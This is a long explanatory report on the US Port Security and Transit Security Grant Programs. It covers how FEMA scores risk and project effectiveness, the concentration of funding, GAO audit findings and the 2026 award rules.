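# The Port and Transit Security Grant Programs and the evidence of their results

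## What are the Port and Transit Security Grant Programs?

The Port Security Grant Program and the Transit Security Grant Program are United States federal programs that help ports and public transit systems pay for protection against terrorism. Both began in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), runs them. The Port program covers sea and river ports, along with the businesses and public agencies that work on their waterfronts. The Transit program covers subways, commuter railroads, city buses and some ferries. The Port program has awarded about $3.47 billion in some 5,300 grants, according to DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Port Security Grant Program (PSGP)* (2026), the notice inviting applications for the 2026 round.

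Ports and transit systems are difficult to protect because they need to be open to function. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted about 360 commercial ports in the country. GAO's *Port Security Grant Program* (2011) describes them as sprawling, easy to reach by water and land, close to crowded cities, and tied into transport networks built to move cargo quickly. In a later review of the Transit program, GAO wrote that the open design of stations and trains lets large numbers of people through but also makes them attractive targets.

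### Origins and legal basis

In January 2002, Congress gave the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) $93.3 million for grants to critical seaports. Congress wrote the port grant program into law that November, in the Maritime Transportation Security Act.

The Act also requires ports, terminals and vessels to have security plans, and the grants exist largely to help carry those plans out. The most important plan for the Port program is the Area Maritime Security Plan, which covers a whole port region. A committee of local port users and public agencies works on it under the Captain of the Port, the Coast Guard officer responsible for that region. Together they name at least three incidents that pose a high risk to their port. GAO's *Port Security* (2025) lists as examples an attack on a crowded ferry or cruise ship, a cyberattack on a port facility, and a release of toxic chemicals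 from a vessel. Under the statute, grant money goes toward implementing the plans and correcting weaknesses that the Coast Guard has identified, and DHS must allocate it according to risk.

The Transit program's start date is less clear, but it was running by fiscal 2006 at the latest. GAO's *Transit Security Grant Program* (2009) counted about $755 million in allocations to transit agencies over fiscal years 2006 to 2008. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Transit Security Grant Program* (2026) traces the program's authority to section 1406 of a later law, usually called the 9/11 Commission Act, which Congress passed in 2007. Here too, Congress was funding security before it had settled the program's permanent rules. The Act requires high-risk transit agencies that take grants to have a security plan based on a security assessment, and to spend the money on items in the plan or the assessment.

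FEMA later took over control of the grants from TSA. Progressive Railroading's *DHS allocates another $388 million for transit security grant program* (2009) reported that by April 2009 FEMA was announcing the final allocations for ten preparedness programs, including the Transit program. GAO's 2011 audit also describes FEMA as the agency that designs and runs the Port program's administrative processes.

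The Coast Guard, generally the lead federal agency for port security, provides maritime expertise and reviews applications to the Port program. TSA staff and the Maritime Administration, part of the Department of Transportation, help with these reviews. TSA inspectors also assess the security of transit agencies. The Secretary of Homeland Security makes the final funding decision in both programs.

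### Who may apply

An organization may apply to the Port program if it is subject to an Area Maritime Security Plan. These organizations include port authorities, state and local agencies such as police and fire departments, and "facility operators", a category that ranges from oil companies to ferry lines and harbor pilots. Private companies can therefore receive grants directly, except for firms that sell security services to ports and vendors that apply on a customer's behalf. Applicants must comply with federal maritime security regulations. A 2023 law also bars grants to users of LOGINK, a logistics data platform that the Chinese government provides.

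An eligible organization may submit one application for each port area, with up to five projects per application. A port area is a group of neighboring ports that FEMA treats as one unit when it assesses risk. There were 131 port areas in fiscal 2024.

Only agencies that DHS names may apply to the Transit program. For 2026 DHS named 25 agencies in 16 states and the District of Columbia, choosing them by ridership and by whether they serve cities that had qualified for an older urban counterterrorism grant. It listed a dollar amount for each agency, and if one does not apply, its share goes to the ones that do. Each recipient needs a security plan based on an assessment less than three years old and must belong to a regional working group on transit security. A ferry system that applies to either the Port or the Transit program is ineligible for the other that year.

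A port police department has to persuade reviewers that its boat or fence deserves money more than another applicant's project. A listed transit agency, by contrast, knows roughly how much it will get before it applies, and may submit projects for review after it receives the award.

### From appropriation to reimbursement

The Port of Galveston, in Texas, won four grants in the 2026 round. One is for a $525,000 project to add video surveillance along the access roads to the port's cruise terminals and cargo areas.

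Congress appropriated the money in the annual law that funds DHS. (The federal fiscal year runs from October to September and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September 2026.) FEMA then published an announcement setting out who could apply, what the grants could pay for and how reviewers would choose. Applications were to open on 24 June 2026 and close on 24 July. DHS warned that registering in the necessary federal systems could by itself take up to four weeks, nearly the whole application period.

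For each project, an applicant writes an "investment justification" that describes the project, the security gap it would close, what it would cost and how long it would take. The budget has to include the applicant's own share of the cost, which was a quarter for Galveston's cameras and is zero for transit agencies.

FEMA screens the applications first. The Captain of the Port then leads a field review, which compares each project with the port's own security priorities. A national panel from FEMA, the Coast Guard, TSA and the Maritime Administration checks the results of the field review and the proposed costs. FEMA separately calculates a risk score for the port area, combines it with the reviewers' judgments in a national ranking, and sends its recommendations to the Secretary.

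DHS planned to make the 2026 awards for both programs by 30 September. The port awards have gone out. The Maritime Executive's *Port of Galveston Strengthening Security with $1.18M in Federal Grants* (2026), a press release from the port dated 24 October, lists Galveston's four grants and their amounts. It is less clear whether the transit awards went out on time.

An award gives the recipient permission to spend, but the money comes later. The recipient has 60 days to accept, and FEMA holds the funds until the recipient has met the conditions attached to them, which can include an environmental and historic preservation review before any building work starts. The port then buys and installs the equipment and claims the federal share, here $393,750, through FEMA's online grants system. This withdrawal is called the draw-down, and recipients have often been slow to reach it. The Port program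 does not reimburse security spending made before the award, so a port that bought its cameras early would have to pay for them itself.

Recipients must finish the work by 31 August 2029. The three-year period began on 1 September 2026, up to a month before the award, so a port that was told of its award on 30 September and took the full 60 days to accept would have about 33 months left. The Transit program has sometimes allowed more time. In 2023, FEMA offered transit agencies either 36 or 48 months.

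### Funding by year

Both programs grew quickly in the 2000s and then shrank. The port figures below come from GAO's 2011 and 2025 reports and the 2026 announcement. The transit figures come from GAO's two transit reviews, DHS and FEMA announcements, and reports of FEMA's allocations by Progressive Railroading (for 2009) and the American Public Transportation Association (APTA) (for 2022). A dash means that none of these sources gives a separate figure for that year.

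| Fiscal year | Port program ($ million) | Transit program ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 93 | – |
| 2003 | 169 | – |
| 2004 | 179 | – |
| 2005 | 141 | – |
| 2006 | 168 | 755 in total for 2006–2008 |
| 2007 | 311 | in the total above |
| 2008 | 389 | in the total above |
| 2009 | 389, plus 150 in stimulus money | 389 |
| 2010 | 288 | – |
| 2011 | 235 | – |
| 2012–2014 | – | – |
| 2015–2017 | – | 614 in total for 2015–2021 |
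| 2018–2020 | 300 in total | in the total above |
| 2021–2023 | 300 in total | 93 in 2022, 93 in 2023 |
| 2024 | 90 | – |
| 2025 | 90 | – |
| 2026 | 95 | 88 |

The 2003 port figure leaves out $75 million that reached ports through a different DHS program, and the 2007 figure includes a supplementary appropriation of $110 million. GAO lists the stimulus money, which came from the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009, separately from regular annual funding. The port figures for 2018 to 2023 are calculated by subtraction from GAO's multi-year totals and come to about $100 million a year. None of the amounts are adjusted for inflation.

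The Port program's regular funding peaked at $389 million in both 2008 and 2009. In 2026 it is $95 million, about a quarter of the peak. The Transit program's funding has fallen by almost the same proportion since 2009. Adjusted for inflation, both have fallen further.

The port column is hard to reconcile with the $3.47 billion that DHS reports. GAO counts about $2.5 billion through 2011 and another $690 million for 2018 to 2024. With the $90 million for 2025, that leaves less than $200 million for 2012 to 2017, or around $30 million a year. That looks too low for a program that gave out $235 million just before those years and $100 million a year just after them. The two agencies are probably counting different things. GAO's older figures are the amounts FEMA announced in advance, while DHS's total is for grants awarded. The $3.47 billion is best read as approximate.

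### Risk, outputs and outcomes

DHS breaks the risk of terrorism into three parts. Threat is the likelihood that an adversary attempts an attack. Vulnerability is the likelihood that the attack succeeds, given that someone attempts it. Consequence is the effect if it does. FEMA multiplies the three to get a risk score:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Multiplying the chance of an attempted attack by the chance that it succeeds gives the chance of a successful attack, and multiplying that by the damage gives the average, or expected, loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a port faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attempted attack each year, that half of such attempts would succeed, and that a successful attack would do $400 million of damage. The expected loss is $200,000 a year. If new cameras cut the chance of success from 50 to 40 percent, the expected loss falls to $160,000,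 so the cameras are worth $40,000 a year. At that rate, a $525,000 project pays for itself in about 13 years. If the threat were ten times greater, the project would pay for itself in about 16 months.

Nobody knows the threat to a particular port precisely. FEMA's risk scores rank port areas against one another, so a high score means that FEMA considers an area riskier than most. The scores do not estimate expected losses in dollars, and they cannot by themselves show whether a given camera is worth buying.

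A camera is mainly meant to reduce risk by lowering vulnerability. It does little to limit the consequences of a successful attack, and it reduces the threat only if it deters attackers. Whether it lowers vulnerability is a separate question from whether anyone installed it. Evaluators call lower vulnerability an outcome, the change that the spending was supposed to cause. They call the installed camera an output, the thing that the money directly produces.

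On Galveston's access roads, the output will be working cameras, which an auditor can count. The outcome would be a smaller chance that an attacker who drives up to a cruise terminal gets through. To achieve that, a person or software has to watch the footage live, recognize the suspicious car, and get officers to the road in time. If nobody looks at the footage until the next morning, the port will have working cameras but hardly any reduction in that risk, though the recording may help the police afterwards.

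There is some evidence about those middle steps. Port users in four locations told GAO for its 2025 report that grant-funded cameras let them respond quickly to incidents they might otherwise have missed. This is testimony that people watch the cameras and act on what they see, which a count of cameras can't show, but it doesn't measure whether vulnerability fell.

DHS's measures for 2026 are mostly counts. The Transit program has output targets of 1,000 security staff trained and 10,000 hours of extra patrols. One of the Port program's measures is the number of funded organizations "achieving" reductions in the vulnerability of crowded places. This sounds more like an outcome, but it doesn't measure the size of each reduction, so a port that made a minor improvement could count as much as one that closed its worst security gap.

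## How does FEMA decide which port projects to fund?

In fiscal 2024, FEMA funded 326 port projects and had no money for another 297 that it and the Coast Guard considered qualified, GAO found in its 2025 audit. FEMA chooses projects by scoring each one and ranking them all in one national list. The public announcement for that year left out parts of the scoring formula, so GAO worked it out from reviewers' scoring rubrics and training materials, FEMA's documents on its risk model, and interviews with officials.

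### How reviewers rate a project

In a field review led by the Coast Guard, reviewers rate each project against six national security goals and three local threats. In 2024 the national goals were cybersecurity, the protection of crowded places, training and awareness, equipment and capital projects, exercises, and planning. The local threats are the high-risk incidents in the port's Area Maritime Security Plan. The 2026 DHS announcement lists four possible ratings: 0 for no help, 1 for minimal help, 3 for moderate help, and 9 for helping significantly or filling the gap.

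The Coast Guard combines these ratings into one score for national goals and another for local vulnerabilities, giving more weight to the goals and threats that it considers most important. The national score then counts for 60 percent of the field score and the local one for 40 percent. Reviewers add 10 percent if the project would protect the wider port and not just the applicant. The national panel adds 20 percent if it serves one of DHS's priorities for the year. That gives the effectiveness score, which FEMA multiplies by the risk score of the port area:

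Field score = (0.6 × national goals) + (0.4 × local vulnerabilities), plus 10% for a port-wide benefit

Effectiveness score = field score, plus 20% for a national priority

Project score = effectiveness score × risk score

The effectiveness score runs from 0 to 100, so FEMA presumably caps or rescales the highest results. The score is a forecast rather than a measure of results, because field reviewers use the written investment justification to judge how well the project would fit national and local aims if the applicant completed it.

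The scoring formula doesn't include cost, so a $20,000 project and a $1 million project with the same ratings get the same score. The national panel checks that budgets are reasonable and can recommend funding only part of a project, but this review doesn't rank projects by how much security they offer per dollar.

All field teams use the same scale, but in some places a committee of port users meets to score the applications, while in others a Coast Guard specialist does most of the scoring. FEMA then compares the results across the country. A team that rated its own port's projects generously would improve those projects' chances, and the national panel would be unlikely to correct this, since FEMA tells panelists to accept the field team's recommendations unless a project is ineligible.

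### How FEMA scores a port's risk

Every project in a port area gets that area's risk score. The score is threat multiplied by vulnerability and consequence, and FEMA scales it from 1 to 100.

FEMA assumes that no port is safe and gives every port area a baseline vulnerability of 40 percent. It then distinguishes between ports using other data, of which GAO describes three kinds: how exposed the surrounding population is to a release of hazardous materials, how many foreign-flagged vessels enter the port, and how many places or vessels there have crowds that an attacker could target. The crowd data come from the Coast Guard's model of maritime risk. The 2011 version of FEMA's model was similar, except that it counted ferry and cruise passengers directly. Before 2011, FEMA treated all ports as equally vulnerable.

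These measure how busy and exposed a port is. In 2011, GAO found that new cameras or training would not lower a port's score.

The baseline also limits how much vulnerability can affect a port's score. If the estimates run from 40 to 100 percent, differences in vulnerability can make one port's score at most two and a half times another's. Larger differences have to come from threat and consequence.

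Risk scores differ greatly among port areas. In 2024, 79 of the 131 port areas, or three-fifths, scored 1.26 or less, which put them within about a quarter-point of the bottom of a scale that goes up to 100.

### What the multiplication does

Suppose a small port proposes a strong project and a large port proposes a weak one. The scores below are invented, though 1.26 and 7 are figures from the 2024 round.

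| | Small port | Large port |
|---|---|---|
| National goals | 80 | 7 |
| Local vulnerabilities | 55 | 7 |
| Field score | 70 | 7 |
| National priority | +20% | none |
| Effectiveness score | 84 | 7 |
| Risk score | 1.26 | 60 |
| **Project score** | **106** | **420** |

The weak project's overall score is about four times that of the small port's project. To match it, the small port's project would need an effectiveness score of 333, but the maximum is 100.

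The actual results in 2024 were nearly as lopsided. GAO calculated that no project in the 79 low-risk port areas could have scored high enough to win an award through the ranking. Even with a perfect effectiveness score of 100, a project there would have had a final score of no more than 126, and FEMA would have run out of money before reaching that score. In a port area with a risk score of 60, a project needs an effectiveness score of only a little over 2 to beat 126.

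Meanwhile, FEMA funded projects with effectiveness scores as low as 7 in New Orleans and San Francisco. If FEMA converts reviewers' ratings to the 100-point scale in proportion, even a project that offered "minimal" help on every goal and threat would score about 11. A project that scores 7 isn't necessarily useless, because a narrow project that completely closes one gap gets no credit on the other goals, which lowers its average. But there is another sign of weakness in New Orleans, where only 61 percent of the port area's grant money from 2018 to 2024 went to projects that reviewers expected to help at least moderately against one of its three main threats. The national figure was 91 percent.

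Multiplying risk by effectiveness is reasonable in principle. If the effectiveness score measured the fraction of a port's risk that a project would remove, the product would be the amount of risk removed, which a risk-based program should maximize.

The effectiveness score measures something other than risk reduction, and the risk score covers the whole port area, while most projects protect only part of it. If one terminal accounts for 2 percent of the risk in a port area that scores 60, a fence around that terminal can affect at most 1.2 points of risk, slightly less than the total for a port area that scores 1.26. FEMA's formula nevertheless scores the fence using all 60 points. The 10 percent bonus for projects with a port-wide benefit is far too small to correct for this.

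FEMA officials told GAO that the decision to multiply the scores was made before 2009 and that Congress had vetted it. In 2021 FEMA considered reducing the weight of risk. For example, it could multiply the effectiveness score by the square root of the risk score. The small port's project in the table would then outscore the large port's project by 94 to 54, but a project at the large port with an effectiveness score of 30 would still beat both, with 232.

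FEMA also considered setting a minimum effectiveness score but left the calculation unchanged. It found that a minimum could spread awards over more port areas but would take money from some high-risk areas whose projects had scored relatively low.

### Caps and the reserve for lower-risk ports

FEMA caps the funding for each of the highest-risk ports, which would otherwise take even more of the money. It works down its ranked list of projects, and once a port area reaches its cap, FEMA skips that area's remaining projects.

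In 2024 the cap was $16.5 million for New York-New Jersey and $8.6 million each for Los Angeles-Long Beach and Houston-Galveston. Puget Sound, Delaware Bay and the Sabine-Neches River, on the border of Texas and Louisiana, also reached their caps. The caps for these six port areas totaled $44.1 million, or 49 percent of the year's money.

When a port area reaches its cap, its applicants compete mainly with each other, because they share one limited sum. The Port of Galveston, for example, then competes with other applicants in the Houston-Galveston area. In Los Angeles-Long Beach in 2024, this competition raised the lowest winning effectiveness score to 26. New Orleans and San Francisco didn't have enough recommended projects to reach their caps, so projects there only had to clear the national cutoff, which their port areas' high risk scores ensured.

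DHS says the caps are meant to stop minimally effective projects in the riskiest ports from beating highly effective ones elsewhere. GAO concluded that the caps FEMA chose in 2024 didn't prevent this. FEMA officials said they may try several sets of caps and pick the one that best suits the program's goals. This gives them a lot of discretion, because they can see who would win before they choose the caps.

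Since 2021 FEMA has reserved 5 percent of the money, $4.5 million in 2024, for highly effective projects in lower-risk port areas. The Coast Guard, which had complained that such places rarely won grants, now recommends the projects. It tries to spread the money as widely as possible and to choose the projects that will make the most difference.

The reserve gives the 79 lowest-risk port areas a chance at funding that they couldn't win through the ranking. It seems to have had a large effect for its size. A Coast Guard analysis found that the number of port areas receiving money rose from 45 in 2020, before the reserve existed, to 73 in 2021.

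### The older system of groups and floors

In 2011, risk determined how much money most port areas got, and people in each port then had more say over which projects to fund. FEMA sorted the port areas into groups by risk and gave each area in the top two groups a fixed amount. Puget Sound, for example, received over $20 million in 2010. A dozen federal, state, local and private-sector officials reviewed the area's proposals and recommended 27 projects by 15 organizations. Port areas in Group III competed with one another for a single sum, and so did ports outside the risk model.

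GAO compared each group's share of the money with its share of the total risk in FEMA's model:

| Group in 2011 | Port areas | Money ($ million) | Share of money | Share of modeled risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 7 | 141.0 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Group II | 48 | 70.5 | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| Group III | 35 | 11.8 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| All other ports | – | 11.8 | 5.0% | not in the model |

The money followed risk fairly closely, but Group II, the middle group, received less relative to its risk. It got $1.7 million for each percentage point of modeled risk, compared with about $2.6 million for Group I and about $3.4 million for Group III.

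FEMA also used "floors" to stop a port area's funding from falling too quickly. A Group I port area could lose no more than 25 percent of its allocation from one year to the next, and a Group II area no more than 50 percent, however much the area's estimated risk had fallen. A senior FEMA official said this helped ports plan long-term improvements.

In 2011 the floors gave 11 port areas $11.6 million more than the risk model indicated, an increase of 26 percent. One Group I port area got $7.3 million of that, which raised its funding about 75 percent above the model's figure. Because the budget was fixed, the extra money had to come from other ports.

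The old system was more predictable. A port area in the top two groups knew its amount when FEMA published the guidance. Port users in one location told GAO for the 2025 audit that their area now wins nothing in some years. The old system's drawback was that a weak project in a well-funded port area competed mainly with other projects in the same area. New Orleans and San Francisco show that the current system has not removed this problem.

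### Concentrate the money or spread it?

FEMA officials describe funding high-risk ports as their main goal. The case for this is that risk varies widely among ports. In the 2011 model, the average Group I port area had nearly 80 times as much risk as the average Group III area. A measure that cut risk by a tenth would therefore remove nearly 80 times as much risk in the Group I area, and it would be unlikely to cost 80 times as much.

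The money is still concentrated under the current system. GAO found that eight port areas received 56 percent of it from 2018 to 2024. The next 31 received 39 percent, another 43 shared 5 percent, and about 50 got nothing. New York-New Jersey alone received $128.7 million.

One reason to spread the money more widely is that repeated spending at the same port brings diminishing returns. A port that has been buying cameras and boats for twenty years has probably closed its most obvious gaps, while a smaller port may still lack basic security. Attackers can also choose their targets, so protecting only the largest ports may make the others more attractive. Nobody can measure the threat to a given port precisely, yet a system that gives three-fifths of port areas almost no chance of funding relies heavily on the accuracy of its scores.

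The formula also doesn't count the program's benefit to port security committees, whose volunteers the Coast Guard relies on. Port users from seven of the nine committees that GAO interviewed said the program is important for getting people involved, especially at small ports, because people come to the committee hoping for a grant.

I̶n these arguments there is good reason to give high-risk ports most of the money and smaller ports some of it.

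In 2024, projects in Los Angeles-Long Beach with effectiveness scores in the low twenties would have lost to projects in New Orleans that scored 7. Neither side's case supports that result, which didn't help the riskiest ports or the smallest ones.

In 2016 the American Association of Port Authorities complained that FEMA was spreading the grants too thinly, according to FreightWaves' *AAPA*. David Espie, the director of security for the Port of Baltimore, said that "at least the top 25" ports should probably get 99 percent of the money. He also objected to the kinds of agencies that were winning grants. The Maryland State Police had received $399,564, although it isn't responsible for security at any port, and Espie believed it would buy small speedboats for rescues on rivers and lakes. The Cleveland park district got $4,286 for an underwater metal detector. Espie wanted regional agencies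 to need a letter of endorsement from the port authority to receive a grant.

An endorsement rule might screen out some doubtful projects, but it would also give port authorities power over agencies that compete with them for money. The 99 percent target is harder to defend because, by GAO's figures, the 25 port areas that received the most money from 2018 to 2024 already had 86 percent of it. Raising their share to 99 percent would have given them about 15 percent more on average, while the other port areas would have lost about 93 percent of their grant money. Baltimore ranked 12th, with $15.6 million.

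### National priorities

The 20 percent bonus is DHS's main way of steering the program toward its current concerns. FEMA introduced it at 10 percent in 2019 and doubled it in 2020, when cybersecurity was the only priority. FEMA aimed to spend half of that year's money on cybersecurity but spent 12 percent.

From 2021 to 2024, projects with the bonus received between 16 and 42 percent of the money each year. FEMA officials told GAO that the general trend was upward and that they believed the bonus was working. But FEMA added another priority in 2022 and tightened the test for the bonus in 2023, so the yearly figures aren't comparable. The bonus is large enough to decide between two similar projects in the same port area, but too small to make up for a risk score that is 50 times lower. It also has no effect if ports don't propose cybersecurity projects.

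In 2024 there were two priorities: cybersecurity and the protection of crowded places. DHS lists five for 2026:

- protecting "soft targets" and crowded places, including faith-based organizations and election sites
- supporting Homeland Security Task Forces, which bring together federal and local police, and fusion centers, which share intelligence between agencies
- cybersecurity
- election security
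- "Border Crisis Response and Enforcement", which includes helping Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to enforce immigration law

Some of DHS's examples have little to do with ports. Its election security examples include meeting federal guidelines for voting systems, and its border enforcement examples include paying staff to screen people in jails for ICE. DHS says the priorities reflect FEMA's work across all its preparedness efforts, which suggests that it wrote the list with other grant programs in mind too. The announcement rules out projects that don't primarily enhance maritime security, so a county shouldn't be able to use a port grant only for jail screening.

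The priorities could still affect which port projects win. To get the bonus in 2026, a project has to stand alone and be dedicated to a priority. A patrol boat that covers the whole port area gets no bonus, even if it sometimes guards a cruise terminal. If that boat scores 70 and an eligible immigration-enforcement project in the same port area scores 60, the bonus raises the second project to 72, ahead of the boat.

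### What FEMA tells applicants

Federal regulations require agencies to publish all the criteria they use to judge grant applications, the weight of each, and any other factors that may affect the choice. The 2024 announcement didn't meet this standard. FEMA officials told GAO that they hadn't known they had to include all the criteria and weights. They said they had left out some of the other factors partly because the Secretary of Homeland Security has discretion over the final awards. They also said they had to balance fuller explanations against a White House instruction to keep announcements short and plain.

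Port users in six locations said they couldn't tell how FEMA turned field scores into awards. In four of these locations, they were sometimes surprised that projects ranked highly in the field review didn't win. The national priority bonus can explain a change of order within a port area, because the panel adds it after the field team has finished its ranking. Every project in a port area has the same risk score, so that score doesn't affect the order.

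In September 2025 GAO recommended that FEMA publish its criteria and weights, disclose the other factors, and assess whether each step of the process serves the program's goals. DHS agreed to all three. By March 2026 FEMA had promised to put the weights in its next announcement. It released that announcement on 24 June, according to Maritime Commons' *FY2026 Port Security Grant Program Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice on a Coast Guard website.

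FEMA kept only part of that promise:

| Part of the selection process | In the 2026 announcement? |
|---|---|
| 60/40 split between national goals and local vulnerabilities | No |
| 10% bonus | Yes, but for all public-sector applicants as well as port-wide projects |
| 20% bonus for a national priority | Yes |
| Multiplication of effectiveness by risk | No, only that FEMA considers both |
| Caps by port area | Yes, as something FEMA may use |
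| Reserve for lower-risk ports | Yes, "up to 5%" |

Disclosing the reserve is the clearest improvement, since FEMA had not done so in 2024. DHS states that port areas with at least 1 percent of the national risk would take priority over those with less, but it doesn't explain how this fits with the ranking. Other parts are careless. DHS promises four core scoring criteria but lists three, and it still applies the 10 percent bonus to a "final score" without defining the term, an omission GAO had criticized in the 2024 version.

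Leaving out the multiplication matters most to small ports. Applicants in a low-risk area who knew about it could see that even a perfect project may have no chance in the national ranking, and that they should write the application to persuade the Coast Guard to use the reserve. A small police department that didn't know about it could spend weeks on an application without knowing how its location affects its odds.

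FEMA told GAO that it was discussing the selection process with the Coast Guard and other agencies every month and would finish its assessment by September 2026. In its latest update, from March, GAO listed all three recommendations as open.

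## How is transit security money divided?

Transit agencies used to compete for grants, as ports still do. For 2026, DHS instead listed a fixed amount for each agency, from $396,051 for Dallas to $31.7 million for New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA). The list does not include a formula. Most public information about how FEMA compares transit systems comes from two GAO audits of earlier rounds.

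### Tiers and equal vulnerability

DHS set up the Transit program in 2005, according to GAO's *Transit Security* (2023). In the early years, DHS sorted urban regions into two tiers by terrorism risk, and each transit agency was placed in its region's tier. GAO found in 2009 that TSA, which then set the program's priorities, had allocated about 90 percent of the money to the highest-risk agencies. Awards to lower-risk agencies depended on risk and other factors, and a national panel reviewed applications from the lower tier. For 2008, DHS also grouped projects by effectiveness.

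The risk model included threat, vulnerability and consequence, but DHS rated every agency equally vulnerable. Suppose two subways carry the same number of riders in cities that face the same threat, but only one has secured its tunnels. The model would have rated them equally risky, although an attack on the unsecured one is more likely to succeed. FEMA made the same assumption about ports at the time. One advantage of the assumption was that an agency that paid for its own guards didn't lose grant money by becoming safer.

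Transit officials had a different complaint. TSA had changed the program's approach, methods and priorities every year since 2006, which made long-term planning difficult.

For the 2012 grants, DHS revised how it measured vulnerability. By then FEMA had stopped using the tiers to make awards, at least officially.

### The risk score in 2021

For its 2023 audit, GAO took apart the 2021 round. FEMA gave each applicant a risk score from 1 to 10, with threat weighted at 25 percent, vulnerability at 25 percent and consequence at 50 percent. The percentages suggest that FEMA added the three parts, whereas the port model multiplies them. FEMA built two of the parts from several measures, and multiplying the weights gives each measure's share of the total:

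| Part | What FEMA measured | Share of risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Terrorist threat to the urban area, on a four-level scale | 25% |
| Vulnerability | Whether the system serves nationally critical stations, bridges and the like, plus miles of underground track | 15% |
| Vulnerability | Special events, such as big games | 5% |
| Vulnerability | Weaknesses in the agency's security program, as rated by TSA inspectors | 5% |
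| Consequence | Average weekday passenger trips | 37.5% |
| Consequence | TSA's ratings of how vulnerable critical transit assets are | 12.5% |

FEMA calculated separate results for trains and buses, then weighted the rail result at 95 percent and the bus result at 5 percent. Weekday rail trips therefore made up about 36 percent of the score. An agency that ran only buses got a zero for rail, which must have left it at or near the bottom of the scale.

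FEMA officials couldn't tell GAO why they weighted rail at 95 and bus at 5. Their predecessors had chosen the numbers when the program began and hadn't recorded a reason. Rail is probably much riskier, since subways pack large crowds into tunnels with few exits. But weights of 80 and 20 would make a bus system count for four times as much, and FEMA had no record showing why those weights would be wrong.

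The last row of the table has a similar history. In 2020 FEMA moved TSA's asset ratings from the vulnerability part of the model to the consequence part, although they measure vulnerability. FEMA reported the change to Congress without giving a reason. Officials told GAO that they didn't document such decisions because the decisions came out of informal conversations.

FEMA also left cyberattacks out of the threat measure. It already used data on cyber threats in two other grant programs, but officials said the data were too broad for transit because they covered whole urban areas rather than individual agencies. GAO pointed out that FEMA's data on physical threats had the same limitation. Cyberattacks were the top threat named most often by agencies that won grants in 2021, with 15 of the 23 listing them.

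### From score to award

A panel of five experts then scored each project, and FEMA added the results to the agency's risk score:

| Component | Maximum points | What DHS told applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of the agency | 10 | Described |
| Risk mitigation by the project | 6.2, or 7.44 with a bonus | Left out one of five factors |
| Regional collaboration | 1.5 | Described |
| Fit with funding priorities | 7 | Left out |
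| **Total** | **25.94** | |

The missing 7-point component covered basic questions, such as whether the project was aimed at terrorism or at ordinary crime. Officials said they had deleted its description by mistake when they added one for the new 20 percent bonus for national priorities. DHS had said it would add this bonus to the final score, where it could have been worth 4.94 points, but FEMA added it only to the risk mitigation score, where it was worth at most 1.24.

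The undisclosed factor in the risk mitigation score was the TSA inspectors' rating of the agency. FEMA argued that applicants didn't need to know about it because they couldn't change their rating while writing an application. The rating also counted toward the risk score, where a worse rating earned more points. If a better rating earned more points for risk mitigation, as GAO's description suggests, the two effects partly canceled out.

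Poor information can change what agencies ask for. One agency told GAO it hadn't applied for a radio upgrade, a high priority, because it understood from the announcement that the project would score badly. But FEMA said it had funded radio projects before.

Adding the scores makes risk less decisive than multiplying them does. A perfect project from an agency with the lowest possible risk score would get 16.94 points. To match it, a project from an agency with the highest risk score would need 6.94 of the 15.94 points available for everything other than risk. A weak project from a high-risk area such as New York could therefore lose to a strong project from a low-risk one.

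In practice the high-risk agencies still dominated the 2021 ranking, and officials changed the results by hand. They produced a series of alternative lists, which they called "option runs", in three main steps:

1. They cut police projects to one year of funding, although agencies could apply for up to three.
2. They removed projects that ranked high mainly because the agency's risk was high, but that the panel had rated poorly. Before this step, no agency from the old lower tier was on the list. Afterwards there were eight.
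3. They added a project that had scored too low, because the agency was in a region from the old upper tier.

FEMA turned down 38 of the 93 applications that scored higher than the lowest-scoring application it funded. It had turned down between 7 and 38 such applications every year since 2015.

The second step is defensible, and a similar step would have helped in the 2024 port round. But FEMA could have published a minimum project score instead of deciding case by case after seeing who would win. The third step is harder to justify because it used a classification that FEMA had officially abandoned a decade earlier.

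Officials also gave inconsistent reasons for the lists. They first told GAO that the Secretary had asked in 2016 for options that spread the money across more agencies and places. They later withdrew that explanation and said only that they believed the Secretary expected to see several options.

### GAO's recommendations

GAO made four recommendations in July 2023, and DHS agreed with all of them. GAO has since closed one:

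| Recommendation | Status | What FEMA has done |
|---|---|---|
| Describe all scoring criteria and weights in the announcement | Partially addressed, February 2026 | Added more detail on how it evaluates applications |
| Choose projects by the published process | Partially addressed, February 2026 | Added information on selection, which GAO still has to check against actual awards |
| Include cyber threats in the risk model | Partially addressed | Searched for data until August 2024 and found no suitable source |
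| Document the model's assumptions | Implemented, January 2025 | Wrote down its reasons, including those for the rail and bus weights |

FEMA now says it leaves out cyber threats because the available data don't cover every eligible agency. That doesn't fully justify the omission, because FEMA has worked around missing data before. When an agency had no rating from TSA's inspectors, whose visits are voluntary, FEMA used the average of the other agencies' ratings. It could do the same for cyber threats, though if most agencies lacked data, the average would be a poor estimate for any of them.

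### Fixed amounts in 2026

The first two recommendations assume that agencies compete on published scores. DHS ended that competition in the 2026 announcement, released in June. FEMA now checks that an agency is eligible for its listed amount, then reviews its projects individually. A project must focus on security, address a weakness found in a recent assessment, and "measurably buy-down risk". These requirements were three of the five questions behind the 7-point score in 2021, but are now pass-or-fail.

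Applicants now know more about how much they will get but less about the reasons, because the list doesn't show how DHS set the amounts or whether it still uses the 2021 weights.

The document also shows signs of hasty editing. DHS gives an expected award range of $431,327 to $33,898,500, but the amounts in its own list range from $396,051 to $31,731,749. The $33,898,500 figure is exactly what the MTA was due in 2025, so DHS probably copied it from the previous year. The cybersecurity guidance, though written for transit agencies, refers to protecting "critical port infrastructure".

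Transit money is even more concentrated than port money:

| Agency | 2026 amount ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Transportation Authority (New York) | 31.7 | 35.9% |
| New Jersey Transit | 9.1 | 10.3% |
| Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority | 7.3 | 8.2% |
| Port Authority of New York and New Jersey | 6.9 | 7.8% |
| Chicago Transit Authority | 6.4 | 7.2% |
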